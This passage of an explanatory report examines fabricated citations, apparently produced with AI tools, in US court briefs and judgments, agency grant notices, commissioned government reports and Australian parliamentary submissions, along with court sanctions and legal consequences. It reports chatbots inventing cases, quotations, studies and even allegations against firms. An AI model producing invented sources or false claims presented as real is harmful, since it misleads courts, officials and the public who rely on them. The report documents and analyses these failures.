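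AI use is better established in a North Carolina case. Derence Fivehouse, a veteran and lawyer, sued the Defense Department over a change to the military health programme's drug coverage. Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney, filed a brief for the department. The *Show Cause Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina records Fivehouse's reply that the brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated several rulings. The false quotations included two attributed to federal regulations.

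Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers found that Renfer had also made "false or misleading statements" about how the quotations got into the brief, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026). Numbers summoned the leaders of Renfer's office to explain why the court should not hold the whole office responsible. At the hearing in March, Renfer admitted he had used AI to help draft the brief and announced he was leaving. Law360's *Prosecutor Resigns, Judge Shows Slide Deck On AI Errors* (2026) quotes him as calling it "the worst decision I've ever made in my 30-year career".

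In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court wrote that the lawyer's lack of candour and position of trust would normally justify a serious sanction. It issued only a public reprimand because he had already suffered professionally.

In November the Justice Department's ethics office announced that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI, as ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reported. The office did not name them, but Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), relying on Bloomberg Law, matches one of the office's two summaries to Renfer. The other lawyer had uploaded protected documents to a public AI program, which did not involve invented references.

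Judges have made the same kind of mistake. In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, let a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix go ahead. A defence lawyer wrote to him that his opinion attributed quotations to rulings that did not contain them and misreported how some cases had ended. Neals withdrew the opinion. In July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. He replaced the order after the state's lawyers pointed out that it named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that the law did not contain.

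Neither judge fully explained the errors until Senator Chuck Grassley asked about AI. In letters Grassley published in October 2025, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. A false quotation in a judgment can do more harm than one in a brief, because lawyers and other courts may cite the judgment as authority.

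In *Kohls v. Ellison*, two plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images, to influence elections. To defend the law, the state filed an expert declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, on the dangers of deepfakes. The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that two of the academic articles he cited did not exist. A third citation listed the wrong authors for a real article.

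Hancock admitted using OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting. He said he had left the word "cite" in his text as a reminder to add references later, and that the model had apparently processed it as an instruction to supply them. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded his declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She accepted that the state's lawyers had not known, but suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI. On the same day she denied the motion to suspend the law.

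In all of these cases except Daghra's, the other side found the errors. That protection weakens when both sides rely on AI. Amir (2026) reported that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used it (*Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

### What courts impose

Most people in the database paid nothing. Among the 50 newest decisions in a version from late January 2026, 21 ended in a warning and nine have no recorded outcome. Courts treated people without lawyers more leniently, giving warnings to 16 of the 28, compared with five of the 21 private lawyers. Judges may think it unfair to punish a layperson as they would a professional. They also have fewer ways to punish laypeople, who have no law licence that could be taken away.

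Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers. The median was $3,000, and 69 were $5,000 or more. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, so a large one may mean only that the other side spent many hours on the problem.

Some courts remove the lawyer from the case or end the case itself. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In New York, another federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported. A client can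 therefore lose a lawsuit over a mistake the client had no part in.

The client's liberty may also be at stake. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in 2026 whose brief contained police testimony that ChatGPT had invented.

Suspension from practice is less common and usually follows more than a failure to check citations. In 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days. He had noticed the invented cases before a hearing, said nothing and then blamed an intern. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. She also owed more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients and other misconduct, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake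 AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), so the penalty cannot have been for the invented cases alone.

Three rulings by federal appeals courts in 2026 carry more weight than these individual orders because a published appeals ruling generally binds the trial courts in its region. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided on 18 February, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500. The court cited Charlotin's count of 239 American cases involving lawyers to show how common the problem had become. The judges said they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". They also noted that their court had considered requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked AI-generated text but decided against it.

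On 3 April, the Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris*, which concerned a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. The court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". In January, a trial judge in California had been more lenient in *Gharavi v. Google*, where a lawyer had cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case and attributed the error to the database Bloomberg Law. The judge accepted that the mistake was inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. *Farris* does not bind courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

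The Ninth Circuit went furthest, fining two lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practising before it for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche* on 3 June. They had filed a motion to correct their brief without disclosing that they had used AI. The court wrote that it might have imposed lighter sanctions if they had disclosed this and apologised. It said that a lawyer who discovers such an error must immediately tell the court and the other side, and say where the error came from.

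A suspension in one court can lead to suspension in others. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended one of the lawyers from the immigration courts for the same six months. He disputed that he had knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit. The board later designated its decision as a precedent.

A lawyer's honesty after an error is discovered often matters as much as the error itself. In August 2026 a federal judge in Michigan dropped a threat of sanctions against a lawyer who had apparently misrepresented several rulings, because the lawyer had responded appropriately, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Declines To Impose Sanctions Against Attorney In Coverage Dispute* (2026). In *Couvrette*, by contrast, the judge called it a cover-up when the lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly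 supported.

Courts also try to match the penalty to each lawyer's role. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two and spared the third, who had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility.

### Whether sanctions deter

When *Mata* became news in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers. He recalled this prediction in May 2025 when he linked to Charlotin's database, which then contained 116 cases and has since grown almost nineteenfold.

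| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 | 3.0 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 | 4.9 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total has risen at a nearly constant pace since December 2025. This could mean sanctions and publicity have begun to work, or newer models invent fewer cases. It could also mean Charlotin and his contributors can process only about five decisions a day, or judges have stopped writing about the milder cases. Each date is when Charlotin added the decision, which may be weeks after the court issued it.

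Vaquill's yearly figures for American lawyers, grouped by decision date, rise from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The pace could have been steady during 2026 if most of the growth came during 2025.

These figures can't show whether sanctions deter people from citing invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI. If that number tripled while the number caught doubled, the share caught would have fallen by a third. Judges and opponents also now know what to look for, so they probably catch a larger share of invented cases than they did in 2023, which would make the problem seem to grow faster than it has.

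The evidence is clearer that a warning does not stop everyone. In *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), a federal court in Michigan told Kimmel in August that he might face sanctions if he used fictitious citations again. By November the court had found more of them in his later briefs. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticised four times within 30 days. That lawyer's record is weaker evidence, because he may have filed some of the briefs before the first criticism.

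The penalties may be too small to deter much. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes an hour, which a lawyer values at $300. A $3,000 fine makes the check worthwhile only if the lawyer expects to pay it more than once in every ten unchecked briefs. Few lawyers can expect that, because many of those caught pay nothing. Embarrassment, lost clients and the risk to a licence may well matter more than the money, but no one has measured their effect.

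A penalty also cannot deter someone who does not know the risk exists. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a search engine, so he did not weigh the effort of checking against the chance of a fine. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers in her cases had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results, even though the American Bar Association had published a formal warning in July 2024. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for a lawyer in late 2026, but it is still plausible for people handling their only lawsuit, who account for most of the American cases.

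Courts' leniency toward candid lawyers encourages them to confess quickly, which saves the court and the other side time. But a lawyer who expects a mild response to a prompt apology has less reason to check the citations before filing. Courts could reduce this problem by charging even candid lawyers for the hours their opponents spent looking for cases that do not exist.

To find out whether sanctions work, researchers would need to draw a random sample of filings, check every citation whether or not anyone had complained, and compare courts or periods with different penalties. *Nature*'s journalists drew a similar sample from scientific papers. No one appears to have published such a sample for court filings, although many filings are public and case citations are easier to look up than most academic references.

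## Government policies, agency decisions and commissioned reports

A policy paper mostly passes between offices of the same government, and each can assume that the previous one checked the references. A court brief, by contrast, goes to an opponent who gains from finding mistakes in it.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

The draft AI policy that Malatsi withdrew in April 2026 came from his department, Communications and Digital Technologies. According to The Next Web, civil servants worked on it, the department consulted specialists, and it went through ministerial review. The draft proposed a national AI commission, a regulator, an ombudsperson, an ethics board, a safety institute and an insurance fund. Nozulela (2026) reported in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* that Cabinet approved it on 25 March and 1 April. The government published it on 10 April and gave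 the public two months to comment.

The Next Web reported that the South African news outlet News24 found the invented references by checking the draft's bibliography. At least six of the draft's 67 academic references were to nonexistent articles in real journals. The editors of three of those journals, *AI & Society*, the *South African Journal of Philosophy* and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, told News24 that they had never published the articles. Their denials are stronger evidence than a failed search, because editors can check their journals' own records. DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) put the share at no less than 10%, which would mean at least seven references, though the difference may only be rounding.

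News24 published its findings on 25 April. Malatsi withdrew the whole draft the next day in a statement on X, which Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026) reprinted. According to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the draft's credibility. He also promised "consequence management", meaning discipline, for those responsible for drafting and quality control. The chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the department assumed AI had been used, advising the department to "skip using ChatGPT this time". Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported only that the sources appeared to be AI-generated.

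The minister announced the draft's withdrawal in April but gave no date for a new one. The legal withdrawal took longer. ITWeb (2026) reported that he cancelled the original notice in a Government Gazette dated 12 June, two days after the deadline for comments.

The Next Web argues that the invented references cast doubt on the whole bibliography and on the analysis behind the policy's proposals. The doubt about the bibliography is fair, since nobody had publicly confirmed that the other references were genuine. But six bad references are not enough to call the analysis into question. The draft took its approach to risk from the European Union's AI Act, which is public, and a government can have reasons to propose an AI ombudsman without relying on a philosophy journal. Still, the people whom the government had asked to comment could not tell which proposals had research behind them. None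 of the proposed bodies had been set up yet, so the main consequence was delay, as the department had to rewrite the draft, take it back to Cabinet and reopen the consultation.

An immigration policy paper from another South African department, Home Affairs, had the same problem and led to two suspensions.

### How invented evidence becomes a legal defect

South Africa's draft had no legal force, so the government could withdraw it. When an agency bases a binding decision on studies that do not exist, the people affected may be able to challenge it in court.

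In the United States, people harmed by a federal agency's decision can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set the decision aside if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges review the agency's reasoning rather than the wisdom of the policy. They check whether the agency considered what the law told it to consider, dealt with the important parts of the problem and gave an explanation that fits the evidence it had. An agency that cites an invented study will struggle to meet the last requirement, because it has claimed evidence that it did not have.

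This came up in *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a 2026 case about grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awards the grants on terms set by Congress, which provided $101 million for 2026. Three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest to developing and testing new ones. Congress set aside a separate $35 million for programmes that teach only abstinence.

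On 23 June 2026 HHS issued two notices of funding opportunity. Under their new terms, every grant recipient would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", by which HHS meant knowing how a healthy body works. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports that more than 50 programmes lost their funding. In July, Hennepin County in Minnesota and King County in Washington State sued, together with a Planned Parenthood affiliate and SIECUS, a non-profit that promotes sex education.

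The plaintiffs looked up the seven articles that HHS cited in the notices and gave the results in the brief asking the judge to suspend the policy, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026). Two of the articles did not exist, so they are invented references in this report's terms. Three more are misattributed references, because in each case the named author had published nothing in the named journal but had published something with a similar title in a different one.

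Correcting the three misattributed references would not have helped HHS, because the real articles did not support its claims. HHS had cited one article on how adolescents make decisions about sex, but it was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. Another reviewed the effectiveness of family planning methods based on fertility awareness. HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, which the plaintiffs said the article does not support.

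The plaintiffs concluded that HHS had probably used AI to write the notices. The errors resemble those Topaz and colleagues found in models' references to real papers, where the first author is often right and other details are wrong. But nobody produced a draft or a chat log. In its written response, HHS said a full discussion of the merits was "not possible in this emergency posture". Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) pointed out that HHS had not defended the references.

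### What the plaintiffs had to show before the evidence mattered

Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) on 19 August. Almost two thirds of its 61 pages come before he considers the quality of HHS's reasoning, because finding a fault in an agency's evidence is not enough to make a court examine it.

The plaintiffs needed a personal stake in the case. HHS argued that they had no such stake in the new notices, because none of them had applied for the new grants by the time they sued. Cooper answered that they had lost the chance to compete on equal terms, and that the law did not require them to file applications they knew would fail.

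They also had to challenge a final decision. HHS said nothing was final until it had chosen the winners. Cooper disagreed, because the notices already determined who could not win. This requirement would protect from legal challenge many of the documents in which people have found invented references. A draft like South Africa's would almost certainly not count as final under the American test, since the government was still asking for comments and the draft bound nobody.

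HHS's last argument of this kind was that Congress had left the choice of programmes to the department. Courts do stay out of some spending decisions, mainly where Congress has given an agency a lump sum without conditions. A court may be unable to review that spending even if every study the agency cites is invented. Here, however, Congress had written conditions into the law, including the one about programmes proven effective, and a judge could compare the notices with them.

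### How much of the ruling rested on the references

Cooper found that the plaintiffs were likely to win, but he did not make a final decision. He warned that his conclusions might change because he had reached them early and without the agency's full file. The table lists his reasons for thinking the policy was arbitrary and capricious.

| Fault in the policy | Why Cooper thought it likely unlawful | Part played by the faulty references |
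|---|---|---|
| Vague conditions | HHS never defined "gender ideology" or what it means to "normalize" sex among teenagers, so grant holders could not know how to comply | None |
| Abstinence teaching for everyone | The evidence before him was that teaching only abstinence does not work in general, and Congress had funded it separately | None |
| Body literacy for everyone | HHS itself noted a "near absence" of standards for teaching it, and did not explain why every grant holder had to adopt it | One sentence and a quotation from the plaintiffs' evidence |
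| Warnings about contraception | HHS seemed to have ignored evidence that birth control does not cause later infertility, and that frightening teenagers about it may lead to more pregnancies | None |
| Parents' right to withdraw children | HHS relied on a Supreme Court ruling about schools without explaining why it applied to programmes held elsewhere | None |
| Limits on discussing sex | A programme cannot prevent teenage pregnancy without discussing teenage sex | None |
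| Unexplained changes | HHS stopped using its own review of the evidence, cut grants from five years to two and gave newcomers extra points, without acknowledging the shift | None |

Cooper wrote that HHS had "(remarkably)" cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI. He quoted the plaintiffs' declaration for the figures of two invented articles and three misattributed ones.

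Judge Cooper would very probably have reached the same result if every reference had been genuine. In October 2025 Beryl Howell, another judge in the same court, had struck down an earlier HHS notice with several of the same conditions because they were vague and HHS had not explained them. Cooper also thought that parts of the new policy might break the funding law itself, but he left that question for later because the plaintiffs' other argument was stronger.

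The references still weakened HHS's case somewhat. Body literacy was a new requirement, and the plaintiffs said that no tested programme was built around it. According to Public Citizen, HHS did not name any programmes that would satisfy the requirement when applicants asked. The seven cited articles were therefore much of the guidance applicants had, but five of the citations did not lead to a useful source.

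Some news coverage gave the references a bigger role. Cooper did not give the order described in the headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Vohnoutka's (2026) headline on the ruling, *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, is also wrong about the grants, because those that HHS had cancelled stayed cancelled.

Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) forbids HHS to carry out the new policy while the lawsuit continues. HHS may still award the money, for instance by issuing new notices on the old terms. Cooper refused to restore the cancelled grants because he was not sure he had the power to do so. Judges disagree about whether the grant agreements count as contracts. If they do, the Court of Federal Claims may have to hear that part of the dispute. In September the two sides were arguing over a request to hold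 the programme's funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

### Why an agency cannot simply swap in a real study

When a court filing cites an invented case, the judge can look up the real law, but judges have less freedom to make up for faulty evidence behind an agency's decision. American courts judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and reject explanations its lawyers offer later.

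Cooper applied this rule when the government's lawyer told him at the hearing that not every programme would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible, but the notices required both, and the lawyer could not rewrite them in court. The same rule should prevent an agency from replacing an invented study with a real one after being sued, but Cooper did not have to decide that because HHS offered no replacements.

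Suppose an agency halves the amount of a chemical that factories may release into rivers, and cites four studies, one of them invented. If the other three support the new limit, a judge may well uphold it, since the Act requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm. If the invented study was the only one that tested the chemical at the new level, the agency has given no basis for choosing that level. It would have to withdraw the limit, find real evidence and decide again. It might set the same limit, but factories would have had a chance to see and dispute the evidence.

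*Hennepin County* is a weak precedent for cases like the second one because it is a preliminary ruling by a trial judge, rests on many other grounds, and applies a law that explicitly requires proven programmes. Still, it shows that a judge can treat nonexistent studies as part of a failure to explain a decision, without requiring challengers to prove how the studies came to be cited.

### Official reports without legal force

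Many government reports are not themselves decisions, so a court usually has nothing to set aside. They can still influence what a government does next.

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that the report misinterpreted some studies and cited seven others that did not seem to exist. *The Trump administration's report on kids' health cites made-up scientific studies* (Smith and Intagliata, 2025) covered the discovery. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written the article credited to her. Other journalists noticed that some of the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in text, which is good evidence that somebody used the software to find or format sources.

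The White House blamed "formatting issues", and HHS corrected the report and said its substance had not changed. A formatting error can garble a title or break a link, but it cannot explain a citation to an article whose supposed author says she never wrote it. Techdirt sees a pattern at HHS that includes this report, the 2026 grant notices and a document about COVID vaccines that the department sent to Congress in June 2025. By Techdirt's own account, however, that document cited unpublished studies and misrepresented real ones, which people have long done without AI.

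The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gave a different explanation after researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) in one of its reports were faulty. The agency said that it had used AI for minor editorial changes. This is plausible, because when someone asks a chatbot to improve a document's wording, the model generates the whole text again, including the footnotes, and can change a title or web address in the process. Jeff Hancock, the expert witness in Minnesota, gave a similar account of his own invented references. If that happened at ENISA, the report may have had correct sources at first and lost some of them in editing. The agency could then restore those sources from an earlier version, which it couldn't do if they had been invented from the start.

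### When the government buys the report

Governments often pay consultants or academics to write reports, which departments then publish under their own authority. A department has usually hired outsiders because it lacks the time or expertise to do the work, so it is badly placed to check the result. The contractor knows that officials will read the draft and may rely on them to catch mistakes. But officials read for the recommendations, so a department can easily publish a reference list whose sources nobody on either side has opened.

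Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations such as appointments. After the department published the review in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found about 20 errors in it, including references to works that do not exist and a false quotation attributed to a judge in a court case over an earlier welfare scheme. The quotation was arguably the most serious error, because the review was partly about whether the system complied with the law.

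Deloitte produced a corrected version, disclosing that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not say publicly that the model had caused the errors. According to the new version, the department held the licence for the AI tool and hosted it on its own systems. That makes it harder to put all the blame on Deloitte, but it does not show that officials knew how the firm was using the tool or had agreed to leave the references unchecked.

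The department said that the review's findings and recommendations still stood. Rudge replied that readers could not trust recommendations built on such a foundation. Each may be right about different parts of the review. Deloitte had examined the department's software and documents, and an invented academic article does not change what it found there. But a statement about what the law requires is weakened if it relies on a false quotation from a judge. To settle this, someone other than the contractor should remove the invented sources and check which recommendations still have support.

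Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a health workforce plan it wrote for Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of nearly C$1.6 million. In November 2025 *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that the plan contained at least four references to research that did not exist. Some credited real researchers with papers they had not written. Deloitte stood by the recommendations and said that AI had not written the report, but that its staff had used AI for a small number of the citations. Models without a search tool are particularly unreliable at producing citations.

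Journalists had already found at least 15 invented sources in the same province's ten-year plan for its schools, which two university professors led. One was *Schoolyard Games*, a film supposedly made by the National Film Board of Canada in 2008. The film does not exist, but a university's style guide uses the reference as an example of how to cite a film. A language model could have learned it from the guide, or a person could have copied the example as a template and forgotten to replace it. The province's education department acknowledged a small number of possible errors in the citations. Nobody has established that AI produced the invented sources, though 15 in one document are hard to explain by copying mistakes alone.

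The Australian government paid for a trial of age-assurance technology, meaning tools that estimate or check how old an internet user is. In August 2026, the references in the trial's report were challenged. Its authors admit that they used ChatGPT to edit the text but deny that it invented any references.

Both parts of that statement could be true, since people also make citation errors, and using a chatbot for editing does not prove that it touched the reference list. The authors may instead have failed to notice what the editing changed. Comparing their drafts from before and after the editing could settle the question. If a disputed reference was in the draft before it went into ChatGPT, the editing did not create it, and the authors should be able to say where they found it. If it first appears afterwards, their denial becomes much harder to believe. Until someone compares the drafts,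 this remains a suspected case.

A refund compensates the department for work it paid for but did not properly receive. It does not help the public, who may have relied on the report for months before anyone noticed the invented references. The department also remains responsible, because readers trust a government report partly because the government's name is on it. The contractor is in the best position to check the sources, since its staff chose them and should have copies. The department can ask for those copies before it pays the final bill. This takes no expertise in welfare law or nursing, and the contractor would be unable to send a copy of an invented source.

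## Public consultations, parliamentary inquiries and filings with regulators

A department that commissions a report can ask the contractor for copies of the sources before it pays. It has no such leverage over people who answer a public consultation, because they are unpaid. Anyone may take part, and if a government asks too much of respondents, it will hear mainly from organisations with enough staff to do the extra work.

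### How a submission travels

The Australian Senate appointed a committee on 30 July 2025 to inquire into false information about climate change and energy. According to *Chapter 1* of its report (Parliament of Australia), the committee advertised the inquiry on its website, wrote to organisations and individuals, and asked for submissions by 12 September. It published 243 submissions and held hearings on ten days between September and March. It had to report by 24 March 2026.

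A small staff, the secretariat, handles the submissions and helps the members prepare the report. Several people in this process could look up a reference, but each has a reason not to.

| Stage | Who could check a reference | Why they may not |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The submitter, who chose the sources | May not know that chatbots invent references |
| Receipt and publication | The secretariat | Has hundreds of submissions, often on unfamiliar subjects |
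| After publication | Rival groups, journalists, and anyone the submission names | Must first come across it |
| Hearings | Committee members, who can question the submitter | See only the witnesses they invite, for a short time |
| Drafting the report | The secretariat and the members | Can cite the submission without opening the study behind it |

The last stage matters most because a claim that gets through it appears under the committee's name. For example, the climate committee reported that 35% of Australians had recently come across misinformation about climate change or the environment. The figure is from a University of Canberra survey, but the footnote cites page 5 of a submission by the university's researchers. This did no harm, since the survey is real and the people who ran it wrote the submission. The committee also repeated "research cited by DIGI", an association of technology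 companies, about who shares misinformation. If a submitter had invented the research behind such a claim, readers of the report would see only a parliamentary footnote and would have to open the submission to find the invented reference.

When a ministry or local council runs a consultation, officials or hired analysts usually sort the responses by theme. Their summary might record that many respondents feared higher costs, without listing the studies those respondents cited. An invented study then has less influence on a minister who reads only the summary. But the summary may still include the claim that the study supported, and the minister has no way to tell that the source was invented.

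### The Bard submission of 2023

In 2023 a group of Australian accounting academics sent a parliamentary inquiry a submission containing material from Google's Bard chatbot. The submission falsely accused accounting firms of involvement in scandals. These hallucinations were claims about the firms' conduct rather than invented references.

iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* covers what appears to be the same case. Senator Richard Colbeck told a hearing that a joint committee of both houses had published a submission with false, AI-generated allegations. Nobody noticed until the accused party objected. He said that the secretariats' capacity to check such things was "clearly limited". The submission mixed AI-generated text with sections that people had written themselves, and Colbeck thought the latter were sound.

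Parliamentary privilege prevented the firms from suing for defamation over the submission, so they had to persuade the committee that the events had never happened. Australian courts may not question what people say in parliamentary proceedings, which include evidence sent to a committee. The rule exists so that a witness can accuse a powerful company or official without fear of a lawsuit, and it protects false accusations as well as true ones. It would not have protected the academics if they had repeated the allegations in a newspaper.

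Richard Pye, the Senate's most senior official, said the contents had "seemed plausible". His staff did not routinely use software to spot AI-generated text, but he hoped that a trial of Microsoft's Copilot might lead to a way of flagging it. Such a flag might have shown that AI wrote part of the submission, but someone would still have had to check whether the allegations were true.

The committee learned of its mistake because the submission accused real firms, which had good reason to complain. An invented study of hospital waiting times would give no one outside the inquiry a similar reason to object, unless it was attributed to a living researcher who heard of it.

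### Rainforest Reserves Australia

In October 2025 Guardian Australia published an investigation of Rainforest Reserves Australia's submissions to state and federal inquiries. *Queensland anti-renewables group cited nonexistent papers in inquiry submissions using AI* (Pam, 2025) reproduced the investigation's opening. The submissions named a wind farm and government authorities that do not exist, and cited scientific articles that the supposed publisher said did not exist. Rainforest Reserves Australia is a conservation charity in far north Queensland that says it originally focused on planting trees. It became known for opposing a few wind farms and now campaigns against renewable energy more generally.

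The charity's submission writer admitted using AI to help write more than 100 submissions to councils and governments since August 2024, or roughly seven a month. The writer also used AI to answer the Guardian's questions.

Some of the charity's other references involved real scholars and real research, but two experts in the United States said that its claims about their work were "100% misleading" and "absurd". A secretariat that checked only whether each source existed would have missed these errors.

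#### The wind farm decision

Two of the submissions were made for a planning decision. In December 2024 a Queensland state agency approved the Moonlight Range Wind Farm, a A$1 billion project of up to 88 turbines near Rockhampton. The following month the deputy premier, Jarrod Bleijie, moved to "call in" the application, which meant he would reassess it. The public had two months to comment, and he cancelled the project in May 2025.

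*Rainforest Reserves Australia questioned over submissions against Moonlight Range Wind Farm* (Beavan, 2025) describes the charity's two submissions, dated 14 March. They warned of "widespread contamination" at the Oakey Wind Farm, which does not exist, and referred to several nonexistent public bodies, including a "Queensland Planning Authority".

Bleijie said in November that he had not considered the charity's submissions. He said he had relied on his department's advice about local opinion, which was that 142 of the 508 comments came from local residents and 88% of those opposed the project. He was also dissatisfied with the developer's plans for its workforce and for removing the turbines, among other things.

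These reasons could well have been enough. But the local comments were not entirely separate from the charity's campaign. Of the 508 comments, 366 came from people who were not local, and 379 people used a tool on the charity's website to lodge theirs. If all 379 were among the 508, at least 13 local residents used the tool, and possibly many more. Nobody has shown that these residents' comments repeated the invented material, or that the material influenced the decision. It is proven that a group put nonexistent evidence before a planning authority, and that the evidence stayed there while the government decided.

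#### What the charity told the Senate

The charity's submission to the Senate's climate misinformation inquiry also referred to a nonexistent wind farm and nonexistent scientific articles, according to the climate news outlet Drilled. Downie wrote in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (2026) that more than one submission to the inquiry contained fake content generated with AI.

On 12 November 2025 the committee questioned the charity in Melbourne, mostly about Moonlight Range. *'Sloppy', 'misleading', and funded by whom?*, a report by RenewEconomy, an outlet that supports renewable energy, describes the exchange. Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, of the governing Labor Party, said that seven of the 15 references in one submission were "completely false". She called this more than half, but it is just under half. She asked about a report on contamination at Oakey and about the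 state environmental protection agency named in the submission, and pointed out that Queensland has no such agency and no wind farm at Oakey.

Steven Nowakowski, the charity's vice-president, replied that he had not written the submission and that the question was a distraction. He also told the committee that a human had written it and AI had only edited it. Ken Carey, a supporter who appeared with him, conceded that "minor factual corrections may be necessary" but said the core evidence was accurate. The journalist Chris Uhlmann, who had come with the group, objected that the senator was accusing a community organisation of disinformation over an error.

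Uhlmann's point about intent is fair, since nobody has shown that the charity knew the references were false. The charity's explanations for the false references are weaker. It called the Oakey Wind Farm a "metadata error" and said the agency names were "legacy identifiers" for older departments. Old names could explain references to agencies that once existed, but they can't explain the wind farm, which never existed. The charity also said it had corrected the errors in final versions uploaded on 17 October, the day before the Guardian published its investigation and about five months after Bleijie cancelled the project.

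AI use is therefore confirmed by admission. It is less certain that AI invented the references, because Nowakowski and the submission writer described AI's role differently. A draft from before the editing could settle the question, as with the age-assurance report.

#### What the committee recommended

The committee published its report in March 2026. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 9*, which contains the committee's conclusions, includes a paragraph on people using AI to write submissions, including those to the committee's own inquiry. The senators suggested a framework to guide submitters on using and disclosing AI. For consultations on energy projects, they said the framework could also set thresholds based on where submitters live and penalties for fraudulent work.

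None of the committee's 21 recommendations mentions any of this. The government can therefore respond to every recommendation without saying anything about AI-written submissions.

### Invented studies from other directions

Members of parliament can submit invented references themselves. In August 2025 Frank Pangallo, a South Australian MP, gave a state parliamentary committee a list of sources for his claims about a harmful algal bloom. He wanted government scientists to review them. According to a speech recorded by the Parliament of South Australia (2025), experts at the state's research institute and other agencies searched extensively for the documents and concluded that they did not exist.

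The speaker, a critic of Pangallo, said Pangallo had first blamed an administrative error, then his staff, and finally admitted using an AI application to compile the list. MacLennan (2025), in *SA Liberals' Star Candidate in Spotlight After AI Algal Bloom 'Admin Error'*, also traced the references to AI and treated the mistake as inadvertent.

The check succeeded because Pangallo gave the list to people who knew the research and asked them to read it. Committees seldom have such specialists available. These specialists were also dealing with an algal bloom, and they spent part of their time looking for papers that did not exist.

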